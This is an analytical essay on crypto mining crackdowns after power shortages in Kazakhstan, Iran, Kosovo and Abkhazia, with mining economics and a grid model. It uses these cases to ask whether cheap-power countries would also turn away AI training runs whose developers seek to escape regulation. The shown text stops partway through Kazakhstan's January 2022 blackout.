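# Crackdowns on crypto mining after power shortages, and whether grid limits would also shut out AI training

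## Crypto mining, power grids and the argument about AI training

Between the end of 2020 and the first days of 2022, Kazakhstan, Iran, Kosovo and Abkhazia (a small Black Sea territory that broke away from Georgia in the 1990s) restricted or banned cryptocurrency mining after their electricity ran short. Miners earn cryptocurrency by running specialised computers that add transactions to the records of a currency such as Bitcoin. They had come to all four places for cheap power.

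The crackdowns may matter for AI because training a large model also takes a great deal of electricity. A developer who dislikes one country's rules might look for another with cheap power and few rules. If such countries tend to turn away energy-intensive computing for their own reasons, they would be poor places to avoid regulation, even without foreign pressure. Whether this inference holds depends on how mining and power grids work, and on how closely AI training resembles mining.

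### What miners do, and why they go where power is cheap

Bitcoin, the best-known cryptocurrency, records payments in a chain of blocks, each holding a batch of transactions. Miners compete to add the next block by guessing numbers. A miner's machine combines each guess with the block's data and runs them through a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number of fixed length. The guess succeeds if the result falls below a target. Almost every guess fails, so the machine keeps trying new numbers. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) compares this to a lottery in which miners use computing power to generate the tickets. The winner collects 3.125 new bitcoins plus the block's transaction fees. When the report came out, the world's miners were together making close to 800 quintillion guesses a second.

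The Bitcoin software resets the target roughly every two weeks so that new blocks appear about every ten minutes on average, however many machines are running. Adding machines therefore doesn't lastingly speed up the production of bitcoins. It gives their owner a larger share of a fixed payout, and other miners have to add machines to keep the share they had.

Miners can run their machines almost anywhere with power and an internet connection, because they don't need to be near customers. Most join a pool, whose server sends each member a draft block and an easier version of the puzzle over the internet, then divides the rewards according to the work each has done. *Bitcoin mining is being banned in countries across the globe* (Tully, 2022) reports that many of Abkhazia's 625 mining farms were in kitchens and bedrooms, and that an estimated 90,000 machines moved from China to Kazakhstan within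 a few months of China's 2021 crackdown.

Bitcoin sells at the same price worldwide, so miners can compete only on cost, and their main running cost is electricity. Cambridge Judge Business School surveyed 49 firms that supplied nearly half of the network's computing power, and found that electricity made up about 81% of their cash operating expenses, which exclude wear on the machines. The median firm paid 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and prices ranged from 2 to 6.5 cents. Most of the surveyed activity was in the United States, so these prices are a poor guide to what people mining at home in Abkhazia pay.

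The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, part of the same school, models the miner's decision with a simple rule: keep a machine on as long as

revenue per kWh ≥ price of electricity per kWh.

At the end of 2024, a previous-generation bitcoin mining machine earned about 8 cents for each kilowatt-hour it used, and newer ones earned 11 to 15 cents. The older machine loses money at a tariff of 10 cents, but at 2 cents it earns four times its power bill, which gives its owner a strong reason to buy more. Cheap power also matters more over time, because the bitcoin software halves the number of new bitcoins per block about every four years. Saaidal Razalli Azzuhri of the University of Malaya told DW that after the April 2024 halving, mining "only makes sense if your power is extremely cheap or stolen".

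### Megawatts, peaks and blackouts

Watts measure power at a given moment, and watt-hours measure the energy used over a period, according to *Measuring electricity*, a primer from the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a kilowatt-hour (kWh) is a thousand watts sustained for an hour. A 50 MW mining farm running all day uses 1,200 megawatt-hours, which costs $54,000 at the survey's median price. The whole Bitcoin network was consuming about 190 terawatt-hours a year in December 2025, an average load of nearly 22,000 MW, according to preliminary Cambridge research reported in The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*.

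Customers pay for the total energy they use, measured in kilowatt-hours, but a grid runs short when demand at any moment, measured in megawatts, exceeds what it can deliver. A grid that can deliver 1,000 MW might supply 600 MW on a mild spring night and 950 MW at peak demand, on the coldest evening in January, when it would have 50 MW of spare capacity. A new 100 MW mining farm would cause no shortage on the spring night but would leave the grid 50 MW short in January. Miners could switch off for those few evenings, and some do. The Cambridge survey recorded 888 gigawatt-hours of such cuts in 2023, probably between 1% and 2% of what the surveyed firms use in a year. Alex de Vries, a Dutch economist who tracks Bitcoin's energy use, told Tully that miners "have absolutely no incentive to shut down in peak periods", because an idle machine earns nothing. That is too strong where a grid operator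 pays miners to stop, but it holds where power costs the same few cents at every hour.

Grids store very little electricity, so generation has to match load from moment to moment. A mismatch changes the frequency of the alternating current, which FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint inquiry by the US energy regulator and the North American grid reliability body, compares to a pulse. North American grids run at 60 hertz, and heavy generators spin in step with that frequency. When load exceeds generation, the missing energy is drawn from the generators' rotation, so they slow down and the frequency drops. Within seconds, automatic controls raise the output of plants with spare capacity. Once these reserves are gone, the operator has to disconnect customers, which engineers call load shedding. If the operator is too slow, relays disconnect them automatically.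 In Texas, the first set of relays cuts off 5% of the load at 59.3 hertz.

Extreme cold knocked out a large part of Texas's power generation in February 2021. S&P Global (2021) reported that the grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for four minutes and 23 seconds in the early hours of 15 February. After nine minutes, more power plants would have disconnected automatically, which could have shut down the whole system. The operator had ordered 10,500 MW of load off the grid by 2:15 a.m. and reached 20,000 MW that evening. More than 4.5 million people lost power, and at least 210 died, most of them from causes connected with the outages. The shortage came from lost supply rather than a surge in mining, but the frequency also falls when load grows and generation does not.

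Shortages can also be local. A street's transformer may overheat while the national grid has power to spare, and Azzuhri mentions long-term damage to transformers and cables among the harms of illegal mining in Malaysia. In a local or national shortage, the operator can black out whole districts in turn, which cuts off households along with miners. It can also ration power by cutting off or limiting chosen customers, and mining farms are an obvious choice.

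### The four crackdowns

Tully's article covers all four cases, and the table follows it.

| Place | Year | Kind of restriction | Immediate trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abkhazia | 2020 | Ban, with raids on homes and businesses | Blackouts in November, after mining raised consumption by some 20% |
| Iran | 2021 | Temporary bans, from May and again from December | Rolling blackouts in the cities in May |
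| Kazakhstan | 2021 | Rationing of power to 50 registered miners, then caps on new mines | Blackouts from July, in a year when consumption rose 8% |
| Kosovo | Turn of 2021–22 | Ban, during a 60-day state of emergency | Outages at coal plants and costly energy imports |

Mining was not the only cause of these shortages. Kosovo's coal plants had broken down, and Iranian officials said mining used only 3% to 4% of the electricity on their grid. That much extra demand can cause a blackout on a system with no spare capacity, but mining can also be a convenient thing for a government to blame.

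In October 2021, before Kosovo acted, Fortune (2021) described a cycle in which miners arrive, blackouts cause an outcry, the government steps in, and the miners leave for the next friendly place with low power costs. It warned of a "rolling disaster" as a growing number of miners crowded into a shrinking number of countries. This account implies that each host eventually closes to miners, but also that they keep finding another.

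### Why anyone asks about AI

An AI training run is the continuous computation, usually lasting weeks or months, that produces an AI model. Several regulatory frameworks identify the models that need most scrutiny by how much computation was used to train them. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) explain in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that the frameworks do this because computation is a rough proxy for what a model can do. They put the power demand of the largest runs in 2025 at well above 100 MW, enough for around 80,000 households.

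A developer might escape such rules by training somewhere else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this regulatory arbitrage and lists it among the problems that are hard to solve without international coordination. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper that criticizes the case for loosening AI rules, OpenAI has warned that arbitrage will drive AI development to jurisdictions with minimal oversight. OpenAI has a stake in lighter rules, so its warning is weak evidence that developers would move. A rule that applies to selling a model, wherever it was trained, would also be harder to escape by moving.

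Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the US executive branch could use existing export controls to stop a leading AI company from leaving, and probably would. If so, the worry applies mainly to developers based outside the US and to US firms that build abroad with the US government's consent.

It matters to them whether a cheap-power refuge lasts. From here on, "refuge" means a place that attracts computing because its electricity is cheap and its rules are weak or absent. *Where Cryptocurrency, Water and Conflict Collide*, from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), describes the ideal mining site in similar terms, as somewhere cold with subsidised electricity and poor regulation. The relevant rules for a miner are mostly about power and licences, while for an AI developer they are about the model, and a country can have strict rules of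 one kind and none of the other.

Governments that want to regulate large training runs need agreements that also cover the countries where developers could move to avoid the rules, unless those countries reliably shut the developers out themselves. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects the risk of such moves to push countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules, though diverging national interests work strongly against this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes the more forceful proposal that only countries that comply with an international agency's safeguards be allowed to import the most advanced chips.

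### The argument in six premises

The argument from mining to AI runs as follows.

1. Cheap power attracts mobile computing.
2. The new load outgrows the grid's spare capacity.
3. The public suffers the shortage and blames the load.
4. The government restricts the load for domestic reasons.
5. The restriction takes hold and lasts.
6. AI training resembles mining in the respects that made the first five true.

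If these premises hold, places with cheap power will close themselves to AI training without pressure from abroad. The first five premises are claims about mining, so we can test them directly against the history of the four places. The third requires only that people believed mining caused the blackouts, whether or not it did. The fifth is the easiest to accept without checking, because the announcement of a ban gets much more news coverage than evasion of it.

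The sixth premise extends the argument to AI. It involves five comparisons, and some may hold while others fail. On the first premise, the resemblance looks doubtful. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modelled the finances of a 100 MW AI data centre and found that doubling the electricity price in the United States would cost it $441 million over its life, out of a value of roughly $10 billion. A one-year delay in getting power would cost $543 million. They call their conclusions tentative, since much of the relevant data is proprietary. Still, the contrast with mining is large, since doubling the median miner's price, from 4.5 to 9 cents, would have made every older machine earning 8 cents run at a loss. AI developers may therefore build where they can connect soonest, even if power is cheaper elsewhere. Data centres in general have also remained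 concentrated so far. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026), which models how new ones could be built in regions with favourable energy, attributes about 85% of data centres' current electricity use to the United States, China and Europe.

The second comparison depends on where the power comes from. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) studies off-grid supply for AI data centres in the United States, and a data centre with its own power plant need not reduce its neighbours' supply. But AI may fit the fifth premise better than mining does. Kryś and colleagues note that large centralised training sites are easy to detect, whereas a few mining machines in a home are not. Splitting a training run among several sites might make it harder to detect.

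### What counts as closure and as outside pressure

Closure means that a refuge stops supplying power to a kind of computing in practice. An unreliable power supply can therefore be a closure even if no law bans the computing, while a ban that miners evade is not one. In November 2021, a co-founder of the Kazakh mining company Xive claimed that some operations were leaving for places like Russia and the United States because Kazakhstan lacked consistent power (Fortune, 2021).

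Abkhazia is a clear case of closure for the farms that the authorities raided, because they cut the cables and ended the supply. Whether they reached enough of the 625 farms to close the whole territory to mining is a separate question. Iran's four-month ban in 2021 is a borderline case because the government meant to let licensed miners back afterwards. It counts here as a closure only for the months when the power was actually off. Even that could be enough to send a developer elsewhere if a training run lasts months.

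Outside pressure means demands, sanctions, treaty duties or conditions that come from another state and target the computing itself. A rise in the price of imported gas does not qualify, even if it leads a government to impose a ban. A clear case is the US chip export rule of January 2025 (since withdrawn), described in Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*. Eighteen countries kept unrestricted access to advanced AI chips, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes faced an effective ban. All other countries could import the chips only under caps and strict checks. If one of these capped countries had turned away a training cluster to stay within its cap, the cause would have been outside pressure, even if the country was also short of power.

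Sweden is the borderline case between a domestic decision and outside pressure. In November 2021 the heads of its environmental and financial regulators called for a halt to Bitcoin mining in Sweden and a ban across the European Union, arguing that miners were using renewable power that Swedish industry needed. A Swedish ban would have been a domestic decision, but other members' governments would have helped to make an EU ban, so it would count as outside pressure only for a member that opposed it and had to comply anyway.

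## Why cheap electricity attracts more mining than a grid can carry

The first two premises are that cheap power attracts mobile computing and that the new load outgrows the grid. Both depend on the gap between what a machine earns from a kilowatt-hour and what its owner pays for that electricity. A given machine earns the same per kilowatt-hour in every country, because its earnings depend on the hardware and the Bitcoin network, but the price of power can differ more than twentyfold between countries.

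### What a kilowatt-hour earns

Miners measure their income by the hashprice, the revenue that a unit of computing power can expect to earn in a day. Here h stands for the hashprice in dollars per terahash per second (TH/s), and a terahash is a trillion guesses. CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* (2026) sets out the calculation:

h = (new bitcoins + fees per block) × blocks per day × price of bitcoin ÷ computing power of the network.

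On 30 November 2026, miners with a combined computing power of roughly 1.04 billion terahashes per second (TH/s) were earning about 453 bitcoins a day. With bitcoin at $58,918, daily revenue per TH/s (h) was $0.0257.

A machine's efficiency, e, is the number of joules it uses per terahash. One joule per second is a watt, so each TH/s draws e watts and uses 24e watt-hours a day, or 24e/1000 kWh. Dividing the day's revenue by the day's electricity gives

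earnings per kWh = 1000h / 24e.

If h is 0.04 and e is 20, a kilowatt-hour earns about 8.3 cents. *Hashrate Index Roundup (August 31, 2026)* (Farahani, 2026) reports that machines using 14 to 19 joules per terahash earned $99 per megawatt-hour, or 9.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, on 31 August 2026, when h was 0.03936. The formula gives the same amount with e at 16.5, the middle of that range.

By 6 December h had fallen to a record low of $0.01904. In *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20*, Belov (2026) compares two Bitmain machines at that value of h. The newer S21 XP uses 13.5 joules per terahash, so it earns 5.9 cents per kilowatt-hour. The older S19K Pro uses 23 and earns 3.4 cents. Owners also have to pay for cooling, repairs, pool fees and the machine itself, so they can afford somewhat less than this for power.

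The hashprice was many times higher during the crackdowns. *Hashprice moderates the electricity demand response of Bitcoin miners* (Majumder, 2026), a study of Texas mining in 2021 and 2022, uses a reference hashprice of $0.15. At that hashprice, a machine as efficient as the S19K Pro earns 27 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### The gap between earnings and tariffs

*The Other Bitcoin Boom*, a 2024 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives power prices for several places. One is Transnistria, a breakaway strip of Moldova whose power station runs on Russian gas that is effectively free. The table subtracts each price from the earnings calculated above. The prices date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are only a rough guide to the gap.

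| Price of power, cents per kWh | Older machine, December 2026 | Newer machine, December 2026 | Older machine, h = $0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abkhazia, 0.5 | +2.9 | +5.4 | +26.7 |
| Transnistria's mining park, 4.3 | −0.9 | +1.6 | +22.9 |
| Kazakhstan, 7.3 | −3.9 | −1.4 | +19.9 |
| United States average, 12.7 | −9.3 | −6.8 | +14.5 |

At the higher hashprice, mining was profitable everywhere in the table, and the profit was nearly twice as high at Abkhazia's electricity price as at the American average. At the December 2026 hashprice, the older machine is profitable only in Abkhazia.

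This is why old machines end up where power is cheapest. *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series* (Harper, Dorey and colleagues, 2026) estimated in July that miners paid an average of 4.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, with about half the network paying between 3.8 and 5.8 cents. At the December hashprice, a machine on 4.8-cent power can use at most 16.5 joules per terahash to break even, and the report put the fleet average at 20.2. When owners switch machines off, Bitcoin's regular difficulty adjustment raises earnings for the remaining miners. But Belov cites an estimate of only 6.59% for the next cut in difficulty, which would raise the older machine's break-even electricity price from 3.4 to 3.7 cents. Its owner can store it, scrap it or sell it to someone with cheaper electricity. On Abkhazia's tariff, the same machine would make a profit of $1.95 a day.

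In August, Harper and colleagues estimated that about a fifth of the world's working mining capacity, some 235 million TH/s, was idle. Part of it was in transit, under repair or shut down for the Texas summer. If the idle machines used 30 joules per terahash on average, running them all would take about 7,000 MW, so a small fraction of them could overwhelm a small country's grid.

A low price doesn't always attract many miners. Transnistria passed a law to encourage mining in 2018 and publicised its 4.3-cent mining park the next year, but RUSI reports that fewer foreign miners other than Russians came than it had hoped. The United States accounted for 75.4% of the power use reported in Cambridge's industry survey, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026). The survey misses most household and illegal mining.

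Low electricity prices for large miners help explain the American share. Majumder cites a contracted price of about $30 per megawatt-hour, or 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, for large Texas miners. That is less than the price asked in Transnistria, and Texas has more dependable courts and contracts. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) argues that profitability alone determines where a mining farm goes, but it also lists a country's mining laws and the stability of its policies as factors. The first premise therefore holds for mining if "cheap" means cheap after accounting for the risk of losing the machines or the power supply. A big company may reject a risky location where a household already lives and runs one secondhand machine.

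### Why the inflow doesn't stop by itself

In most markets, including wholesale electricity, a rush of buyers raises the price until some of them drop out. *Modeling and Analysis of Utilizing Cryptocurrency Mining for Demand Flexibility* (2022), which simulates mining on a synthetic version of the Texas grid, warns that the added load could push up local power prices. A site paying those prices would eventually become unprofitable. Under a fixed tariff, the price stays the same even when the grid has no spare capacity, so each machine a miner adds is as profitable as the first.

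A subsidised tariff also makes it harder to add supply. Suppose a utility sells power for 2 cents a kilowatt-hour but spends 6 cents to produce or import it. A 100 MW mining load running all year would use 876 million kilowatt-hours and lose the utility about $35 million that it could have spent on lines and power stations. Viktor Vershinin, a senior manager at Abkhazia's state power distributor, blamed the territory's shortages on years without investment, meters or higher tariffs, and called mining only the last nail in the grid's coffin. The engineers interviewed for OC Media's *Abkhazia moves to shut down cryptomining as blackouts escalate* all said that nobody would mine there if electricity had a fair price.

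Falling hashprices don't protect the host grid either, because miners worldwide share the loss of earnings caused by new machines. The Bitcoin network draws an average of 15,800 MW, based on Cambridge Judge Business School's estimate of 138 terawatt-hours a year, which is lower than the more recent figure. An extra 1,000 MW of similar machines would reduce earnings by about 6%, so the older machine would earn 3.2 cents instead of 3.4, still over six times Abkhazia's tariff.

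Each miner bears almost none of the shortage. One S19K Pro draws 2.76 kilowatts, too little for anyone to notice on a 1,000 MW grid, and its owner keeps all the income. Even blackouts don't make mining on cheap power unprofitable, because a machine uses no electricity while it is off. In the winter of 2020–21, Abkhazia cut the supply for six hours a day. At the December 2026 hashprice, such cuts would reduce an S19K Pro's daily profit from $1.95 to $1.46, while a household without a miner would lose its heating. A company that has borrowed to buy new machines has more to lose from interruptions, so unreliable power may drive out large farms before small ones.

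A home mining machine adds little load to the grid while it replaces heaters that would otherwise be drawing as much power. One Abkhazian who mined at home told OC Media, "I don't overload the grid." He had turned off two oil heaters and let the machine warm the house instead, and he said it used about the same amount of power. But a miner has reason to run the machine on warm nights too, and a neighbour who adds one without giving up any heaters adds its full load.

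Mining machines also arrive much faster than power stations can be built. Tully's figure of 90,000 machines moving from China to Kazakhstan within a few months would mean roughly 250 MW of demand if each drew as much as an S19K Pro. A power station usually takes years to plan and build, and even repairs can be slow. Abkhazia needed replacement power from Russia for more than 14 months because of renovation work at its main hydroelectric plant. The Congressional Research Service points out that a utility that builds for miners may raise everyone's rates to recover the cost. The utility also risks being left with the plant, since miners can leave long before it has recovered that cost.

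### A model grid

The grid in the earlier example can deliver 1,000 MW and has 5% of that, or 50 MW, to spare at peak demand. Suppose that on the coldest day of the year its ordinary customers use 950 MW for two hours in the evening, 920 MW for the four hours around that peak, 850 MW for another ten hours and 750 MW for eight hours at night. Miners then add a constant load day and night.

| Mining load | Total load at the peak | Shortfall at the peak | Hours of shortage that day |
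|---|---|---|---|
| 0 MW | 950 MW | none | 0 |
| 50 MW | 1,000 MW | none | 0 |
| 100 MW | 1,050 MW | 50 MW | 6 |
| 150 MW | 1,100 MW | 100 MW | 6 |
| 200 MW | 1,150 MW | 150 MW | 16 |

The first 50 MW of mining, about 18,000 older machines, causes no cuts if everything works. Beyond that, each extra megawatt of mining adds a megawatt to the shortfall at the peak. The shortage lasts six hours until mining passes 150 MW, then jumps to sixteen because the long daytime stretch also runs short. People could see blackouts on only a few evenings one winter and then, after a fairly small increase in mining, for most of the day.

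On a real grid, power cuts would begin sooner, because an operator needs some reserve in case a power station fails. If the model grid loses a 40 MW generator on the coldest evening, it can still deliver the 960 MW that remains, enough for its ordinary customers. Adding only 25 MW of mining leaves it 15 MW short. Someone could fairly blame that blackout on the generator failure or on the miners, since the grid could have handled either one alone.

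The same arithmetic applies to a single street. If a transformer can supply 400 kilowatts to 100 homes that each draw 3 kilowatts at the peak, it has 100 kilowatts to spare, and 37 S19K Pro mining machines would overload it. OC Media reported that half of Sukhumi, Abkhazia's capital, lost power in December 2020 after equipment at one substation caught fire. The distributor blamed illegal mining connections.

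Who loses power depends on whether the operator can find the miners. With 100 MW of mining, the model grid has to shed 50 MW at the peak. If the mining is done in large farms with their own connections, the operator can cut half of the mining load and no one else's. If the machines are scattered through homes and workshops, it has to black out whole districts in turn. Miners make up 100 of the 1,050 MW of load, so they then bear less than a tenth of the cuts and other customers lose about 45 MW, although without mining there would be no cuts.

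### Could miners switch off at the peak?

A mining farm can stop quickly and lose little except the income from the hours it is off. In the model grid with 100 MW of mining, the miners could prevent every power cut on the coldest day by shutting down 50 MW for two hours and 20 MW for four, giving up 180 of the 2,400 megawatt-hours they would otherwise use that day. For much of the year they could run on power nobody else wanted. According to the study of the synthetic Texas grid, miners could earn substantial revenue by offering this flexibility, and mines beside wind farms in West Texas could use electricity that would otherwise go to waste.

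A profit-seeking miner will do this only if running at the peak costs more than it earns. That requires a contract under which the hourly price can rise above 1000h/24e, or one that pays the miner to stop or lets the operator disconnect the farm. *High Resolution Modeling and Analysis of Cryptocurrency Mining's Impact on Power Grids* (2022) includes simulations of miners who run only when the real-time price is below $40 per megawatt-hour, or 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is close to the older machine's limit in December 2026. If h were $0.15, its owner would keep mining until the price passed $272 per megawatt-hour.

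Texas has contracts of this kind. Large users there can face wholesale prices that change through the day, and Hashrate Index's *Hashrate Markets* explains that a mining site's use in four 15-minute windows each summer determines its transmission costs for the next 12 months. Miners therefore try to predict these peaks and switch off for them. Majumder found that mining load fell by about 9% during summer afternoons in 2021 and by about 39% in 2022, after allowing for the industry's growth. Harper and colleagues counted more than a dozen occasions for such shutdowns in the first ten days of July 2026. They think the shutdowns were one cause of a 5% fall in the difficulty of Bitcoin's puzzle on 11 July.

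But miners respond less to electricity prices when mining pays well. At the median hashprice in Majumder's preferred model, a 10% rise in the wholesale price reduced mining load by about 3%, once prices were high enough for miners to react. When the hashprice was in the top quarter of its range, they hardly reacted. A grid operator that relies on miners to shut down therefore also depends on the price of bitcoin. Miners may be least willing to stop during a boom, when more of them are arriving.

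A subsidised tariff removes the incentive to switch off at the peak. On Abkhazia's tariff, the older machine makes the same profit of 2.9 cents per kilowatt-hour at the peak as at any other time. The utility could pay miners to stop, but the subsidy makes that expensive. A newer machine gives up $54 of profit for each megawatt-hour it doesn't use on Abkhazia's tariff, compared with $16 at Transnistria's price. To cover that $54, the utility would have to pay the miner more than ten times what it charges for the same electricity.

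Even so, paying miners $54 per megawatt-hour to cut their use by 180 megawatt-hours would cost less than $10,000 on the model grid's coldest day, which looks inexpensive compared with a blackout. But such a scheme is hard to run. The operator needs meters that record when each miner uses power, and it must limit who may join, because paying people to leave machines idle gives them a reason to bring more. Abkhazia's president put the cost of installing household meters at about $13.5 million. A simpler contract would give miners cheap power only if the operator could disconnect them at will, but that works only for farms the operator knows about.

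Switching miners off for a few hours also does little when a country is short of energy for a whole season. Abkhazia's hydroelectric plant gets very little water in winter, and in early 2021 the territory had to limit its use to about 8 million kilowatt-hours a day to make its Russian supply last. A 50 MW mining load running all day would have used 15% of that. Stopping it for six hours every evening would have saved less than 4% of the daily limit.

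## Kazakhstan: rationing, charges and licences

Kazakhstan has restricted crypto mining without ever banning it outright. It legalised the business in 2020, cut off much of the miners' power in the winter of 2021–22, raided unregistered farms, taxed and licensed the rest, and in 2026 began offering large miners ten-year electricity contracts. These six years of changing policy are a good test of the premise that restrictions take hold and last.

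### The boom of 2021

Companies began building large mining farms in northern Kazakhstan around 2017, because coal-fired power stations there produced more electricity than the region used. The government encouraged them. *Kazakhstan welcomed the Bitcoin miners that China banned* (McGregor, 2021) reports that the country had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in supporting mining since 2019, hoping for a new source of revenue. Cambridge data tabulated in *A Discussion on the Kazakh Energy Crisis of 2021* (Basile, 2022) show Kazakhstan's share of world Bitcoin mining growing from 1.4% in September 2019 to 4.1% a year later. China banned mining in May 2021. Kazakhstan's share was 8.8% by June and 18.1% by August, second only to that of the United States.

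Hugo Estecahandy spent part of 2023 interviewing miners in Kazakhstan for *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan*. A sales manager at Enegix, one of the biggest firms, told him that after the Chinese announcement he took dozens of calls a day from owners looking for somewhere to plug in their machines. Enegix had just built a 180 MW farm at Ekibastuz, near the country's largest power stations. A woman who ran a few farms in the south, none above 5 MW, got calls from investors who offered millions of dollars and knew nothing about mining.

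The location of the mining machines mattered as much as their number. The north has the coal and the power stations, but its winters reach −40°C and blowing snow ruins machines housed in shipping containers, so a farm there needs a proper building. Smaller operators preferred the milder south, which has few power stations and shares a grid with Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan. The lines from the north can't carry enough electricity to cover the south's shortfall. KEGOC, the state-owned company that runs the national grid, found that consumption in the first ten months of 2021 rose 5.7% from a year earlier in the north and 11.6% in the south.

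National electricity demand had been growing by 1% or 2% a year. In November 2021 the energy minister, Magzum Myrzagaliev, said it had grown by 8% since the start of the year, or about 1,000 to 1,200 MW, and attributed the increase to mining. CoinDesk's *Kazakhstan’s Crypto Miners Face New Regulations After Contributing to Power Shortages* reported that Almaty, the largest city, had a total blackout in mid-July. By October, KEGOC was scheduling outages for some customers.

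### How much of the shortage came from mining

Officials could only guess the total mining load because many miners had not registered. The estimates below come from CoinDesk and Bloomberg's *Bitcoin Miners Who Flocked to Kazakhstan Now See ‘Zero Potential’* (2021).

| Source of the estimate, autumn 2021 | Registered miners | Unregistered miners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy minister | 600 MW | 340 MW | 940 MW |
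| Energy ministry | almost 700 MW | 250 MW | about 950 MW |
| Deputy minister's upper estimate, with the minister's figure for registered miners | 600 MW | 1,000–1,200 MW | 1,600–1,800 MW |

The Cambridge data put the computing power of Kazakhstan's miners at 5.5 million TH/s in September 2020 and 21.9 million in August 2021. If the average machine used 50 joules per terahash, the mining load rose by roughly 800 MW, from about 275 MW to about 1,100 MW. This estimate is rough because the 50 joules is an assumption and Cambridge locates miners by their internet addresses, which they can disguise. But it is much closer to the ministry's 950 MW than to the deputy minister's upper estimate. A mining load of 1,800 MW would also imply that miners had added about 1,500 MW in a year. KEGOC put the whole increase in national demand at 1,500 MW, which would leave no room for ordinary growth.

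Mining's power demand grew by about 675 MW on the lower official total. Mining therefore probably accounted for between just under half and four-fifths of the extra demand, depending on which figures one combines. Ordinary growth and economic recovery from the pandemic could explain the rest.

The grid then lost supply in October, when the country's largest power station shut two units for maintenance, according to Bloomberg. The units had a combined capacity of 1,000 MW, or about 5% of national supply. The head of Enegix instead told CoinDesk that three large coal plants had failed, but he also put the loss at 1,000 MW. The higher demand and lost supply together left the grid 2,000 to 2,500 MW worse off than a year before, and mining accounted for about a third of that.

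The equipment was also old. bne IntelliNews' *How cryptocurrency mining froze a Kazakh city* cites a government finding that around 65% of regional power grids were in a poor state, and the World Bank had warned in 2017 that a deficit was coming. Kazakhstan had about 21,000 MW of installed capacity that year, but ageing plants can't all run at full output and the lines limit how much power reaches the south.

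The second premise, that the new load outgrows the grid's spare capacity, is fairly well supported in Kazakhstan. KEGOC was already cutting off miners in September, before the two units went out of service, which also supports this premise. But the October shortage would have been far milder if the power stations had been running, and a country with newer lines might have absorbed the same inflow.

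### Cutting off the miners first

KEGOC began by limiting supply to some miners, mostly in the south. Enegix said its farms lost power for four to six hours a day at peak times. Denis Rusinovich, who had helped build some of the first large farms, knew of a two-day shutdown in October. Two other miners told CoinDesk that they had not been forced to shut down.

The energy ministry also considered capping new mines. A draft of 1 October would have limited each new mine to 1 MW and all new mines together to 100 MW, for two years. This would have limited growth in the load without reducing the 950 MW already on the grid. Bloomberg reported in December that the ministry had dropped its plan to restrict new miners after a public consultation and had instead amended existing law to let KEGOC limit or reduce supply to miners during a shortage or to prevent an emergency. CoinDesk still described the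 cap as a proposal in late January. The cap that Tully lists among Kazakhstan's restrictions may therefore never have taken effect.

In theory, rationing suits a peak shortage better than a cap, because miners need to stop only for the few hours when the grid is short. In the south, KEGOC cut power for much longer than that. Didar Bekbauov, co-founder of the mining company Xive, told Bloomberg that his 10 MW site in Taraz at first had no power about half the time, then 80% of the time, and after a few weeks had none at all. He closed it, and some of his investors shipped their machines to Russia and the United States.

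His trouble began after the owners of the industrial site had filled in the government's paperwork about the mining there. The woman with the small southern farms told Estecahandy a similar story. She declared her farms in 2021 to pay the right taxes, and soon afterwards police officers and electricity company staff arrived and asked her to shut down. One policeman laughed and said they had found her only because she had registered. Undeclared farms she knew of kept running.

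Two stories are weak evidence about the whole country, but they fit how rationing works, because miners who register are the first to lose power. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev seems to have recognised this problem. On 29 October he told the energy minister to set up rules letting registered miners work without further restrictions. The minister repeated the promise on 10 November. Two weeks later, Xive announced that it was closing its southern farm.

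### Were the miners scapegoats?

"They're trying to make mining a scapegoat," Bekbauov told Bloomberg, blaming officials for telling everyone that miners had overloaded the system. Other miners pointed to the worn-out power stations and the World Bank's old warning. All of them had money at stake, but bne IntelliNews accused Kazakh officials more broadly of turning to populist measures to divert attention from their own part in such failures.

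The objection is partly right. If mining caused about a third of the October shortage, most of it had other causes, and the state was responsible for much of the neglected equipment. Power company employees had also given some of the illegal farms access to electricity. Near Taraz, for example, investors in a former textile factory allegedly paid bribes of up to $3,000 to staff of the local grid and supply companies, then bought electricity at a preferential rate, officially to make clothes.

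But the miners' argument doesn't show that mining was harmless. An extra 700 or 800 MW in one year was several times the normal growth in demand, and no operator could have replaced old power stations as quickly as trucks brought machines over the Chinese border. It was also sensible to disconnect miners first, since they lose little but income. The rationing was unfair mostly because it fell hardest on registered farms, when the government itself said that unregistered ones might be using twice as much power.

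### The cut-off and the blackout of January 2022

On 21 January 2022 KEGOC sent a memo to 196 companies that generate, transmit or trade electricity. Gkritsi's *Kazakh Crypto Miners Cut Off From Electricity Supply Until End of January* quotes its order that the planned supply to miners "is completely canceled" from 24 January until midnight on 31 January. KEGOC said it would consider easing the limits if conditions improved. It did not need to visit each farm, because it could tell suppliers to schedule no electricity for miners. This method missed farms that stole power or bought it under another description, because no supplier had scheduled electricity for them as miners.

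On 25 January, the day after the cut-off began, all of southern Kazakhstan lost power for around twelve hours, along with Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan. KEGOC said an "emergency imbalance" in the shared Central Asian system had caused a power surge on the 500-kilovolt line linking Kazakhstan's north and south, which then disconnected.

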